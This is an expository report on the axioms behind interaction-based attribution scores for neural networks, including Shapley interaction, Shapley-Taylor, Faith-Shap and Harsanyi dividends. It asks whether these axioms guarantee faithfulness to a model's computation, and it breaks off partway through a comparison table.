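# Axioms for interaction-based attribution, and whether they make an attribution faithful

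## What an interaction score is, and two things "faithful" can mean

An attribution explains a single numerical prediction by a neural network. It gives each part of the input, such as a word in a sentence or a patch of a photograph, a score for its contribution. Interaction-based attribution also scores each pair of parts, each triple, and so on up to some limit. Researchers have proposed several conflicting rules for computing these scores, and they usually defend a rule with axioms, which are conditions that any acceptable score ought to meet. Most of the mathematics comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how players who earn something together should divide it.

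Groups of words matter because words change each other's effect, and negation is the usual example. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, expect a network that rates the sentiment of a text to show an interaction between "not" and the "good" or "bad" it modifies. If it doesn't, they write, the network needs fixing. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use a trickier sentence from a film review, "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words singly give "never" and "fails" a positive score each, though neither word is praise. Blanking out "never" changes the model's prediction from positive to negative because "fails" follows it, and a list of six single-word scores can't record that dependence.

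### Masking and the value function

To find out what a word contributes, we replace it with something uninformative, called the baseline, and run the network again on this masked input. For the baseline, Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest a word outside the network's vocabulary, a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that normally represent the word, or the average value of that input over the training data. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) uses a row of empty words as the baseline for the phrase "not very bad".

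The network's answer also has to be a single number. For a sentiment classifier, Kang and colleagues use the logit of the positive class, the raw score before the network converts it into a probability. For a model that writes text, they measure how likely the model is to produce its original answer after parts of the prompt are removed. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses the log odds of the correct class, log(p/(1 − p)).

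With those choices made, the network and the input define a value function v. If N is the set of all n inputs and S is any subset of N, v(S) is the network's output when only the inputs in S are unmasked. So v(N) is the output on the original input, and v(∅) is the output when everything is masked. The value function is a table with 2ⁿ entries, so filling it in takes 1,024 runs of the network for ten words and more than a million for twenty. Every score discussed below is computed from this table alone, without further use of the network's weights or internal activations.

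The table depends on what "taking away" means. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish three common versions. The first replaces the removed parts with a fixed baseline. The second averages the output over many fillers drawn from reference data. The third averages the output over realistic inputs that share the parts that were kept. The two averages are equal when the parts of the input are statistically independent, but the words of a sentence are not. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they say the value function is often the most consequential choice in methods built on game theory.

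Another worry is that a network may never have been trained on anything like a sentence with half its words blanked out, so its output on one may reveal little about how it processes ordinary sentences. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this in its definition of faithfulness, which an attribution based on masking can meet only if the model was trained on masked contexts.

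### From differences to the Harsanyi dividend

An invented sentiment network, given the input "not bad" and its parts, outputs v(∅) = 0, v("not") = −1, v("bad") = −2 and v("not bad") = 1. Each word alone gets a negative score, and the two together get a mildly positive one.

The basic measurement is the discrete derivative: the change in output from unmasking an input i while some other set T is already unmasked, v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T). With "bad" masked, unmasking "not" lowers the score by 1. With "bad" visible, unmasking "not" raises the score from −2 to 1, a gain of 3. The same word has two different effects in two contexts, and the gap between them, 3 − (−1) = 4, is the discrete derivative for the pair. Written out for any two inputs i and j it is

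v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

This is zero if i and j do not influence each other's effect. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) defines the derivative for a larger group recursively, as the change in the derivative for all members but one when the remaining member is added.

The Harsanyi dividend, after the game theorist John Harsanyi, is the discrete derivative of a group taken where everything else is masked. For a group S,

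I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where |S| is the number of inputs in S, also called the order of the interaction. A subset enters with a plus sign if it lacks an even number of the members of S and with a minus sign if it lacks an odd number. For three inputs a, b and c the formula gives v(abc) − v(ab) − v(ac) − v(bc) + v(a) + v(b) + v(c) − v(∅). For "not bad" the results are these:

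| Unmasked words S | Output v(S) | Dividend I(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | −1 | −1 |
| "bad" | −2 | −2 |
| "not" and "bad" | 1 | 1 − (−1) − (−2) + 0 = 4 |

The dividends add up to −1 − 2 + 4 = 1, the output on the full phrase. Many authors call a dividend a "Möbius coefficient". Others call it an AND interaction, because the 4 enters the sum only when "not" and "bad" are both unmasked. The scores depend on the baseline. If a different way of masking "not" changed v("bad") from −2 to −3, the dividend of "bad" would become −3 and that of the pair would become 5, even though the network and the phrase had not changed.

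The dividends would have added up to the right total with any other numbers too. For every S, the dividends of all subsets of S sum to v(S). Ren and colleagues state this as their first theorem. To prove it, we substitute the definition of I into the sum and collect the terms that contain v(R), for a fixed subset R of S. There is one such term for every set T that lies between R and S, with a plus or minus sign depending on how many inputs T has beyond R. If S has m more inputs than R, the signs add up to (1 − 1)^m, which is zero whenever m is at least 1. Only the term with R = S remains, and it equals v(S).

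The argument uses no property of neural networks, so it holds equally for a trained network, a network with random weights, and a table of random numbers. The dividends are 2ⁿ numbers that encode 2ⁿ other numbers without loss, and other encodings do the same. Kang and colleagues use a Fourier transform, which rewrites the same table in terms of whether an even or odd number of inputs in a group is present. On the "not bad" table it gives −0.5 as a constant, −0.5 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 1 for the pair, and these also reproduce all four outputs exactly. An exact match on masked inputs is therefore no evidence about the network if the list of dividends is complete. The match is informative when a short list reproduces the outputs nearly as well, and a good deal of research argues that this happens in trained networks.

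The dividend measures a group's joint effect in only one rather extreme context, where the rest of the input is blank. In a longer input, the same pair has many possible contexts. An interaction index is any rule that turns v into a score for every group up to a chosen maximum order, and indices differ in how they combine the contexts.

### The Shapley value

Most attribution in practice scores only single inputs. The best-known such score is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to split a group's winnings. It is calculated by unmasking the inputs one at a time, crediting each with the change it causes, and averaging these credits over all possible orders. In "not bad", the word "not" earns −1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, an average of 1. The word "bad" earns −2 or 2, an average of 0. Ren and colleagues give an equivalent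 recipe, which divides every dividend equally among the members of its group, so that "not" gets −1 + 2 and "bad" gets −2 + 2. The Shapley value is appealing because it is provably the only single-input score that meets four axioms together: linearity (the score for a weighted sum of value functions is the same weighted sum of the scores), symmetry (inputs that v treats alike score alike), dummy (an input that never changes the output scores zero) and efficiency (the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅)).

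The split is fair, but it loses information. "Bad" scores zero although unmasking it changes the output by 2 points in either context. A different network that outputs 1 whenever "not" is present and ignores "bad" also has Shapley values of 1 for "not" and 0 for "bad". The single-word scores are the same for both networks, but the dividend of the pair is 4 in the first and 0 in the second.

### Looking inside the network

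Mechanistic interpretability instead explains a network by studying its internal parts, and tests the explanation by changing those parts and watching what happens to the output. The narrow definition in *Mechanistic?* (2024) requires causal mechanisms at the level of the network's intermediate representations, which excludes any method that only compares inputs with outputs. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field has no agreed formal definition of a mechanistic description, but many researchers work on the assumption that activations encode variables, called features, that successive layers combine features in structured circuits, and that the circuits together implement algorithms a person could at least partly follow. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, from early studies of single neurons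 in image networks to circuits for arithmetic in toy models, and then to methods that extract features from models with billions of parameters. Complete accounts are still a distant goal. Full decomposition was long the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, but in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a shift over the past year towards work that can help AI safety immediately or within 18 months.

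### Faithful to what?

Both research communities want their explanations to be faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one accurately represents the reasoning process behind the prediction. An explanation can have one property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers tested for faithfulness without a consistent formal definition, relying instead on a few unstated assumptions. The most relevant here is what they called the Model Assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, one can test an explanation's faithfulness by checking whether it reproduces the model's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg described the assumption but did not defend it. They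 also thought perfect faithfulness was unattainable and called for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

A simple pair of networks breaks the Model Assumption. The adding network works exactly as the dividends suggest. It subtracts 1 for "not", subtracts 2 for "bad", and adds 4 if both are present. The flipping network first computes the sentiment of the other words, which is −2 for "bad". If it then finds "not", it reverses the sign and subtracts 1. It outputs 0 for nothing, −1 for "not", −2 for "bad" and 2 − 1 = 1 for "not bad". These outputs match the adding network's, so the two networks have the same value function and the same dividends. But only the adding network uses the number 4 in its calculation.

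Later authors gave the two properties separate names. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. They call it explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values for each layer closely match the model's activations there, over some distribution of inputs. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, adopt the distinction and add that methods which explain a finished model from the outside typically aim for behavioural faithfulness. In plainer terms, interaction scores are faithful to the outputs if they reproduce what the network outputs on masked inputs, and faithful to the computation if they correspond to steps the network carries out internally.

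In the attribution literature, "faithful" nearly always refers to outputs. Kang and colleagues define it as R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs on masked inputs that the explanation accounts for. They estimate it from 10,000 random masks per input. Tsai and colleagues explain that the "faithful" in *Faith-Shap* means that the scores of the groups inside any subset should add up to roughly v of that subset. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) studies the explanations that language models give of themselves. It uses a looser principle of the same type, that a faithful explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

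Even this weaker property has versions that conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three standard measures. Infidelity is the error an explanation makes in predicting how the output responds to perturbations. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when only the selected words remain, and comprehensiveness is how far it falls when those words are deleted. The paper proves that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree when words are redundant. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "brilliant", "superb" alone may be enough to keep the prediction positive, while deleting "superb" may change nothing.

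Some researchers who work with dividends draw conclusions about more than a network's outputs. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) base the faithfulness of their explanations on two properties: the explanations closely match the network's output on every masked input, and they use few interactions. Besides AND interactions, they use OR interactions, which count when at least one member of a group is unmasked. From those two properties, the researchers infer that the interactions can be regarded as "primitive inference patterns encoded by the ANN" (artificial neural network). They contrast this with mechanistic interpretability because they think the whole network encodes an interaction, so there is no particular neuron or circuit in which to look for it.

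All the evidence for the match and for the short list comes from the table v, but a claim about inference patterns is about what happens between input and output. The question is whether some set of axioms, alone or together with the shortness of the list, guarantees that interaction scores are faithful to the computation as well as to the outputs.

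## What the uniqueness theorems prove: shared axioms and recursion

Linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency together determine a unique score for single inputs, the Shapley value. Game theorists, and later machine-learning researchers, wanted a similar theorem for groups of inputs. The axioms were easy to extend to groups, but the extended versions permit many different indices. The first remedy was an extra axiom called recursion, which leads to scores that no longer add up to the network's output.

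### The four axioms for groups

Below, k is the maximum order, and φ(v, S), or φ(S) for short, is the score that an index gives to the group S under the value function v. The statements follow Tsai and colleagues, and each applies to all groups of at most k inputs.

Linearity means that φ(av + bw, S) = aφ(v, S) + bφ(w, S) for any two value functions v and w on the same inputs and any numbers a and b. It keeps the scores in the units of the output, so doubling the output doubles the scores. It also lets us explain the gap between two outputs by subtracting their scores. If v is the logit for "positive" and w is the logit for "negative", then φ(v − w, S) = φ(v, S) − φ(w, S).

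Two inputs i and j are symmetric if v(T ∪ {i}) = v(T ∪ {j}) for every set T containing neither. The symmetry axiom requires that φ(T ∪ {i}) = φ(T ∪ {j}) for every such T with fewer than k members. Swapping i for j never changes the masked output, so any difference between their scores would have to come from something other than the network. Game theorists usually state a slightly stronger version, in which relabelling the inputs must not change any score.

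The dummy axiom says that if an input i has no effect, meaning v(T ∪ {i}) = v(T) for every T, then every group containing i scores zero. In *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal use a broader version in which i may have an effect, as long as it is the same in every context. That constant effect is i's individual score, and every larger group containing i still scores zero because i never changes another input's effect.

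Efficiency fixes the total:

Σ φ(S) = v(N) − v(∅), summed over all non-empty groups S of at most k inputs.

The scores are then shares of one quantity, the change in output from masking nothing instead of everything. Tsai and colleagues consider this critical, since the scores can be hard to interpret without a fixed total. The axiom also makes the scores depend on k, because they must add up to the same number whether the list contains only singles, singles and pairs, or triples as well.

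### One answer for single inputs, many for pairs

The uniqueness proof for single inputs is short, and it shows where the argument fails for pairs. Let u_T be the value function that outputs 1 when every member of T is unmasked and 0 otherwise. Game theorists call this a unanimity game, but "AND game" describes it better. Because the dividends I(T) of all subsets T of S add up to v(S), every value function is a weighted sum of AND games, v = Σ I(T) u_T. By linearity, a rule's scores on AND games determine all its other scores.

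In the AND game for a group T of t inputs, the inputs outside T are dummies and score zero. The inputs inside T are interchangeable, so they have equal scores. By efficiency these scores sum to 1, so each input in T gets 1/t. Adding the scores over all AND games, each weighted by I(T), gives the Shapley value, φ(i) = Σ I(T)/|T|, where the sum is over the groups T that contain i.

Set k = 2 and take the three-way AND game, in which v = 1 only when a, b and c are all unmasked. A network that outputs 1 only on the complete idiom "kick the bucket" would have this value function. There are no dummies. By symmetry, every single input gets the same score x and every pair gets the same score y. Efficiency gives one equation in these two unknowns, 3x + 3y = 1. We can give each pair 1/3 and each single input 0, each pair 0 and each single input 1/3, or each pair 1/2 and each single input −1/6.

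One index gives each individual input its Shapley value and every pair zero, whatever the value function. It satisfies all four shared axioms, so those axioms don't guarantee that an index will detect an interaction. With ten inputs and k = 2, the axioms leave one free choice for AND games of each size from two to ten, or nine numbers in total.

Three of the axioms do narrow the field to a single family. As Roubens and Grabisch (1999) proved in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, an index that satisfies linearity, dummy and symmetry must have the form

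φ(S) = Σ p(s, t) Δ_S v(T), summed over all sets T that share no input with S.

Here Δ_S v(T) is the discrete derivative of S when T is already unmasked, and s and t are the sizes of S and T. For a given number of inputs, the weight p(s, t) depends only on those sizes. Every index in the family is a weighted sum of a group's joint effects in different contexts, and the indices differ only in their weights. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) rearranges this sum so that each run of the network on a masked input contributes to every score at once. Switching to another index changes only the multipliers applied to the masked outputs.

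### How recursion builds pair scores from single scores

Roubens and Grabisch closed the gap with recursion. For any group S of two or more inputs and any member j,

φ(v, S) = φ(v with j present, S without j) − φ(v with j absent, S without j).

Both terms on the right refer to smaller games in which j is no longer an input to score. In one game, j is always unmasked, and a set T is worth v(T ∪ {j}) − v({j}). In the other, j is always masked, and T is worth v(T). Subtracting v({j}) shifts all the outputs by a constant and doesn't affect the scores.

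With the phrase "not bad", each smaller game contains the single word "not", and the pair's score is simply its dividend, 4.

A longer input contains other words, and the single scores have to average over them. Suppose the single scores are Shapley values and we want the score of the pair {i, j}. With j always unmasked, the Shapley value of i is a weighted average of v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {j}) over sets T of the other inputs. With j always masked, it is an average of v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) with the same weights. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the pair score, a weighted average of the discrete derivatives Δ_ij v(T). The weights are the usual Shapley weights for a game of n − 1 inputs, t!(n − t − 2)!/(n − 1)!, where t is the size of T. According to Fujimoto and colleagues, the game theorist Guillermo Owen defined this pair score first, and Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered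 it twenty years later.

Repeating the step for triples and larger groups produces the Shapley interaction index:

φ(S) = Σ [t!(n − s − t)!/(n − s + 1)!] Δ_S v(T).

Recursion can also start from a different single-input score. The Banzhaf value is the plain average of an input's effect over all 2^(n − 1) contexts, and from it we get the Banzhaf interaction index:

φ(S) = Σ [1/2^(n − s)] Δ_S v(T).

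Both sums run over all sets T that share no input with S. The Shapley version gives the same total weight to each context size, from empty to full. The Banzhaf version gives the same weight to every context, so contexts with about half of the other inputs unmasked receive the most total weight because there are more of them.

The corresponding theorem states that the Shapley interaction index is the only index that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry, recursion and efficiency. Efficiency is narrower here than in Tsai and colleagues' list, because it constrains only the single scores, which must add up to v(N) − v(∅). The theorem for the Banzhaf index replaces efficiency with 2-efficiency, which requires that when two inputs are merged into one, the merged input's score equals the sum of the two original scores. This property is attractive for text because token boundaries are partly arbitrary.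 Fujimoto and colleagues point out that recursion determines all the group scores from the single scores, so in both theorems the other axioms are needed only for single inputs.

Without recursion, the axioms do not determine the group scores, even if we require Shapley values for single inputs. In *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*, Marichal and Roubens constructed an index that matches the Shapley values for single inputs but differs from the recursive scores for pairs and larger groups.

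All of these indices have a common description in terms of random masking. Set the group S aside and unmask every other input independently with probability x. The joint effect of S in a context T is the sum of the dividends of S together with each subset of T, and a particular subset of m inputs is fully unmasked with probability x^m. The expected joint effect of S is therefore

Σ x^(|T| − |S|) I(T), summed over all groups T that contain S.

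At x = 0 this is the dividend of S, and at x = 1/2 it is the Banzhaf interaction index. Averaging evenly over x from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley interaction index. The chaining index is also an average over x, but it gives more weight to larger values for groups of two or more. Setting x = 1 measures the group's joint effect with the rest of the sentence visible, and Fujimoto and colleagues have an axiom that selects this index too. So choosing among these indices means deciding how much of the surrounding text should be visible when we measure a group.

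### The three-way AND game and the missing total

In the three-way AND game, the only non-zero dividend is I({a, b, c}) = 1, so each input has a Shapley value of 1/3.

For the pair {a, b}, the recursion takes a's Shapley value with b present and subtracts its value with b absent. Both values come from smaller games with inputs a and c. When b is present, the output is 1 whenever a and c are both unmasked, and a's Shapley value is 1/2. When b is absent, the output is always 0, so a's Shapley value is 0. The pair therefore scores 1/2. The same method gives the triple a score of 1.

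| Index | Each single input | Each pair | The triple | Total of singles and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Chaining | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 3 |
| Harsanyi dividend | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Efficiency for k = 2 requires the scores to total 1. Under the Shapley interaction index, the three single-feature scores of 1/3 and the three pair scores of 1/2 total 2.5, and adding the triple's score of 1 makes it 3.5. The totals also differ in the two-word example "not bad", where the Shapley values of 1 and 0 and the pair score of 4 add up to 5, but the output rises by 1.

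An index whose single scores are Shapley values does not generally satisfy efficiency. Those scores already sum to v(N) − v(∅), so the group scores would have to sum to zero, and in general they don't. The excess also grows with the size of the interaction. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that in an AND game with n inputs, each pair scores 1/(n − 1), so the pairs together score n/2. With twenty inputs, the pair scores sum to 10, although the network's output never exceeds 1.

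### Harsanyi dividends satisfy both axioms

Harsanyi dividends satisfy both recursion and efficiency, so the two axioms don't contradict each other. To check recursion, we split the alternating sum that defines I(S) into the terms where j is unmasked and the terms where j is masked. The unmasked terms add up to the dividend of S without j in the game where j is present. The masked terms add up to minus the dividend of S without j in the game where j is absent. Efficiency holds when k = n, because the dividends of all the non-empty groups add up to v(N) − v(∅).

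Dividends avoid the clash because the dividend of a single input i is v({i}) − v(∅), its effect when all other inputs are masked. In the three-way AND game, these single-input dividends are all zero, so the full amount is left for the triple.

When k = n, the four shared axioms and recursion together allow only one set of scores. A lone input that raises the output from 0 to 1 scores 1. In a two-way AND game, the pair therefore scores 1 by recursion, and the single inputs score 0 by efficiency. In a three-way AND game, recursion gives the triple a score of 1 and each pair a score of 0, because the single inputs scored 0 in the two-way game. The single inputs again score 0 by efficiency. The pattern continues for larger AND games, and the resulting scores are the dividends.

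If we stop at k = 2, the five axioms are still compatible, but they produce odd scores. In the three-way AND game, recursion still gives the pairs zero, and since triples aren't scored, each single input gets 1/3. In the four-way AND game, recursion gives each of the six pairs that same 1/3. The pairs then total 2, so each single input must score −1/4 to bring the overall total back to 1. A three-way interaction therefore shows up entirely in the single scores, and a four-way interaction makes them negative. It's hard to see why anyone would want such an index, but it shows that recursion and efficiency are incompatible only if we also require Shapley values for single inputs.

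Dividends satisfy all five axioms for any table of numbers, so satisfying them is no evidence that dividends describe how a network works. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) acknowledge that a dividend could be "just a mathematical transformation" that makes the scores add up, and they look to experiments for further support.

### n-Shapley values restore the total

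A full list of dividends has 2ⁿ entries, so people usually want a shorter list with the same total. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, construct such a list by correcting the Shapley interaction index. They call the result n-Shapley values. Their n is the maximum interaction order, which this report calls k.

For k = 2, the pairs keep their Shapley interaction scores, and each single input gives up half of every pair score it takes part in:

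φ(i) = Shapley value of i − ½ Σ φ({i, j}), summed over all other inputs j.

Subtracting half of a pair's value from each of its two members cancels what the pair adds to the total. In the three-way AND game, each single input gets 1/3 − ½(1/2 + 1/2) = −1/6, and each pair gets 1/2. The total is 3 × (−1/6) + 3 × 1/2 = 1, as efficiency requires.

For higher orders, the procedure goes up one order at a time. When the list expands to groups of size k, each new group R enters with its Shapley interaction score. The procedure also adds that score, multiplied by B_(k − s), to each smaller group of size s inside R, where B_0 = 1, B_1 = −1/2, B_2 = 1/6 and so on are the Bernoulli numbers. These multipliers keep the total unchanged at every order. For example, going from pairs to triples, a triple with score 1 adds 1 for itself, −1/2 to each of its three pairs and 1/6 to each of its three singles, for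 a net change of 1 − 3/2 + 1/2 = 0.

In the three-way AND game, that step changes the pair scores from 1/2 to 0 and the single scores from −1/6 to 0, and it gives the triple a score of 1. These scores are the Harsanyi dividends. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the scores always equal the dividends when k equals the number of inputs, so their family runs from Shapley values to Harsanyi dividends. For values of k in between, the scores do not satisfy recursion. With k = 2, for example, recursion would require the pair score in the three-way game to equal a single score in the two-way game, but the pair score is 1/2 and the single score is 0.

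The corrected single scores are also counterintuitive. In the three-way AND game, no input ever lowers the output, yet each one scores −1/6. Dhamdhere and colleagues make a similar complaint about a model that adds 1 for each of three inputs and a further c when all three are present. A reader would expect each input to score 1, the amount it adds by itself. The same correction instead gives 1 − c/6, which is below 1 when c is positive and below zero when c exceeds 6. (They print 1 − c/3, but their own formula gives 1 − c/6.)

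These oddities come from interactions too large for the list. If every group of more than k inputs has a dividend of zero, n-Shapley values of order k equal the dividends, and Bordt and von Luxburg show that the same is true of the two best-known rivals that satisfy efficiency. The methods differ only in how they handle the effects of larger groups. This difference matters because such effects can be common. Bordt and von Luxburg found a great deal of high-order interaction in a random forest that predicts income, and even more in some nearest-neighbour classifiers, which classify a case by looking up the most similar training examples. That procedure is simple, so a long list of interactions doesn't have to mean a complicated computation.

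Estimating interactions up to full order isn't always practical either. When the value function is an average over reference data, Bordt and von Luxburg could estimate a three-way interaction precisely with enough samples. They could reliably detect a seven-way interaction but not measure it well, and with too few samples they saw spurious lower-order interactions.

### Is recursion a natural axiom?

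Tsai and colleagues argue that recursion is less natural than the four shared axioms. They say it serves only to secure uniqueness, by fixing how the scores of larger groups follow from those of smaller ones, and that it may mean giving up other desirable properties. They also dislike that the Shapley interaction index gives a group the same score whatever the maximum order.

The intuitive case for recursion is that an interaction between two words, a and b, should measure how much one changes the importance of the other. This intuition is reasonable, but it doesn't lead to recursion in particular. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) starts from much the same idea and measures how each input influences another input's attribution. In recursion, b is either always present or always absent, and it never shares credit with a. In the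 scheme of Baniecki and colleagues, b takes a share of the credit once it is present. For a pair in the three-way AND game, their scheme gives 1/3 when the influence in both directions is added up, while recursion gives 1/2.

Fujimoto and colleagues offer a better defence of recursion, although they too found the axiom technical and "tailor-made". They consider groups whose members have no effect until all of them are present. Li and Zhang's example of an interaction, "green hand" meaning a beginner, would be such a group if neither word affected the output without the other. The network might as well receive "green hand" as a single token, so it seems reasonable that the pair's interaction score should equal the score of that merged token. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, given linearity, symmetry and a version of dummy for groups of this kind, this merging condition is equivalent to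 recursion. In the three-way AND game, merging a and b leaves a two-way game between the merged input and c, and the merged input gets half the credit. One can judge the merging condition on its merits, so Tsai and colleagues go too far when they describe recursion as only a device for uniqueness.

The merging argument also explains why the pair scores don't add up to the output. We can merge a with b, b with c, or a with c, but we can't do all three at once. Each score measures a separate hypothetical merge, so their sum need not equal the output.

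The majority game, whose output is 1 when at least half of the inputs are unmasked, is a harder case for defenders of the Shapley interaction index. With three inputs, two are enough, yet the index gives each pair a score of zero and the triple a score of −2. Dhamdhere and colleagues find this counterintuitive because a majority first forms with two inputs. Each pair's zero is the average of two joint effects, which are +1 when the third input is masked, because both inputs in the pair are needed, and −1 when it is unmasked, because either one is enough. The average is correct, but a reader who sees only the zero will miss both effects. Dhamdhere and colleagues also report that as the number of inputs grows, the sum of the scores over all groups keeps switching sign and its magnitude grows without limit, while the output stays between 0 and 1.

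Whether this counts against recursion depends on what the scores are for. Shapley interaction scores are a coherent measure of how strongly a group of words acts together, averaged over contexts, and they don't need to add up for that purpose. But attribution methods are usually meant to break one prediction into parts, and the scores fail at that. That is why Dhamdhere and colleagues and Tsai and colleagues both gave up recursion to keep efficiency. To make the answer unique again, the first group added the interaction distribution axiom, and the second fitted the scores to the masked outputs by least squares.

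## Keeping efficiency: the Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap indices

An explanation that stops at pairs has to account for the effects of triples and larger groups. The Shapley interaction index counts these effects several times, so its scores add up to more than the output. Efficiency requires counting each larger effect exactly once, and a further rule is needed to assign it to particular scores.

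### The Shapley-Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues use the interaction distribution axiom, which they state for AND games. In the AND game for a group T, every smaller group inside T with fewer than k members must score zero. For the idiom "kick the bucket" with k = 2, the three words each score zero and the pairs share the idiom's whole effect. The aim is for a single word's score to reflect only what the word does by itself. Groups of exactly k members are exempt, because the effects of larger groups have to be assigned somewhere. Dhamdhere and colleagues concede that these top-order scores therefore mix a group's own effect with those of larger groups, and that the mixing decreases only as k rises and the explanation gets longer.

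Together with the four shared axioms, this one leaves a single index, and the proof takes a few lines. In the AND game for a group T of t inputs, dummy gives zero to every group with a member outside T. Interaction distribution gives zero to every smaller group inside T unless it has exactly k members. If t is less than k, only T itself is left, and efficiency gives it 1. If t is at least k, the groups of k inputs inside T are left. By symmetry they score alike and by efficiency they sum to 1, so each gets 1/C(t, k), where C(t, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from t. Linearity extends this to all value functions:

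φ(S) = I(S), if S has fewer than k members;

φ(S) = Σ I(T)/C(|T|, k), summed over all groups T that contain S, if S has exactly k members.

In the three-way AND game with k = 2, each single input scores 0 and each pair scores 1/3.

We can also get the pair scores by unmasking the inputs in a random order. We stop just before unmasking the first member of the pair, measure the pair's joint effect, and average over all orders. In the three-way AND game, a and b have a joint effect only if c is already visible. Since c comes before both of them in a third of all orders, their score is 1/3. The Shapley interaction index merges a and b before shuffling, so c comes first half the time and the score is 1/2.

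The "Taylor" in the name refers to the Taylor series, which approximates a function from its derivatives at one point. Let g(x) be the expected output when we unmask each input independently with probability x. Then g(0) = v(∅), g(1) = v(N) and g(x) = Σ I(T)x^|T|. If we expand g around x = 0, where the input is blank, the first-order term at x = 1 is the sum of the single-input dividends, the second-order term is the sum of the pair dividends, and so on. The Shapley-Taylor scores below order k are the individual dividends in these terms, and the scores at order k add up to the remainder.

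Dhamdhere and colleagues tried the index on a hundred sentences from film reviews. The negation in "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed" accounted for 0.778 of the total change in output. In a review that began with "A crisp psychological drama", the pair "A" and "crisp" scored 0.48, although "A" by itself scored almost nothing. They think the network weights "crisp" more heavily when it opens the review.

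### Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues object that this axiom leaves too little information in the lower-order scores. With k = 2, a single word's score depends on only two entries in the table: the output with everything masked and the output with only that word visible. The word's effect when other words are visible has no influence on its score. They replaced the axiom with a regression.

Game theorists already knew that the Shapley value solves a regression problem. Suppose we want one number per input, such that for every set S the numbers in S add up to roughly v(S). With n numbers and 2ⁿ outputs, an exact match is usually impossible, so we minimise the squared errors, giving some sets more weight than others. For one choice of weights, the solution is the Shapley value. Faith-Shap extends the sum to groups:

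minimise Σ μ(S) [v(S) − Σ φ(T)]².

The outer sum runs over all sets S, and μ(S) is the weight of S. The inner sum runs over all subsets T of S with at most k members, including the empty set, whose score is a constant.

Tsai and colleagues call any index that solves this problem for some positive weights a Faith-Interaction index. Every such index satisfies linearity, whatever its weights. It satisfies symmetry exactly when the weight of a set depends only on its size. The dummy axiom restricts the weights much more. If all the weights are finite and symmetry also holds, two numbers determine every weight.

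Tsai and colleagues prove that efficiency holds if and only if the empty and full sets both have infinite weight in the regression. Efficiency requires the scores to reproduce v(∅) and v(N) exactly, whereas a regression with finite weights allows a small error on those two outputs if that reduces the errors elsewhere. In practice, an infinite weight is a constraint, so we match those two outputs exactly and minimise the errors on all the others.

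For a set of s inputs, with s from 1 to n − 1, the four axioms then require weights proportional to

(n − 1)/(C(n, s) · s · (n − s)).

These weights give the Shapley value when k = 1, and they are largest for nearly empty and nearly full inputs. With eleven inputs, a set with one input visible has 126 times the weight of a set with five visible, although there are 42 times as many sets of five. Faith-Shap is the regression with these weights, and it is provably the only Faith-Interaction index that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency.

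With three inputs, the six sets other than the empty and full ones have equal weights, so we can solve the three-way AND game by hand. Let x be the score of a single input and y the score of a pair. Efficiency requires 3x + 3y = 1, so y = 1/3 − x. The scores predict an output of x when one input is visible and 2x + y = x + 1/3 when two are, and the true output is 0 in both cases. Minimizing the error x² + (x + 1/3)² gives the Faith-Shap scores, x = −1/6 and y = 1/2. The Shapley-Taylor scores predict one-input outputs perfectly but are off by 1/3 on each two-input output, so their total squared error is twice that of Faith-Shap.

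n-Shapley values, which correct the Shapley interaction index so that its total comes out right, are also −1/6 and 1/2 in this game. The two methods differ from four inputs on:

| Index (k = 2) | Three-way AND: single | Three-way AND: pair | Four-way AND: single | Four-way AND: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
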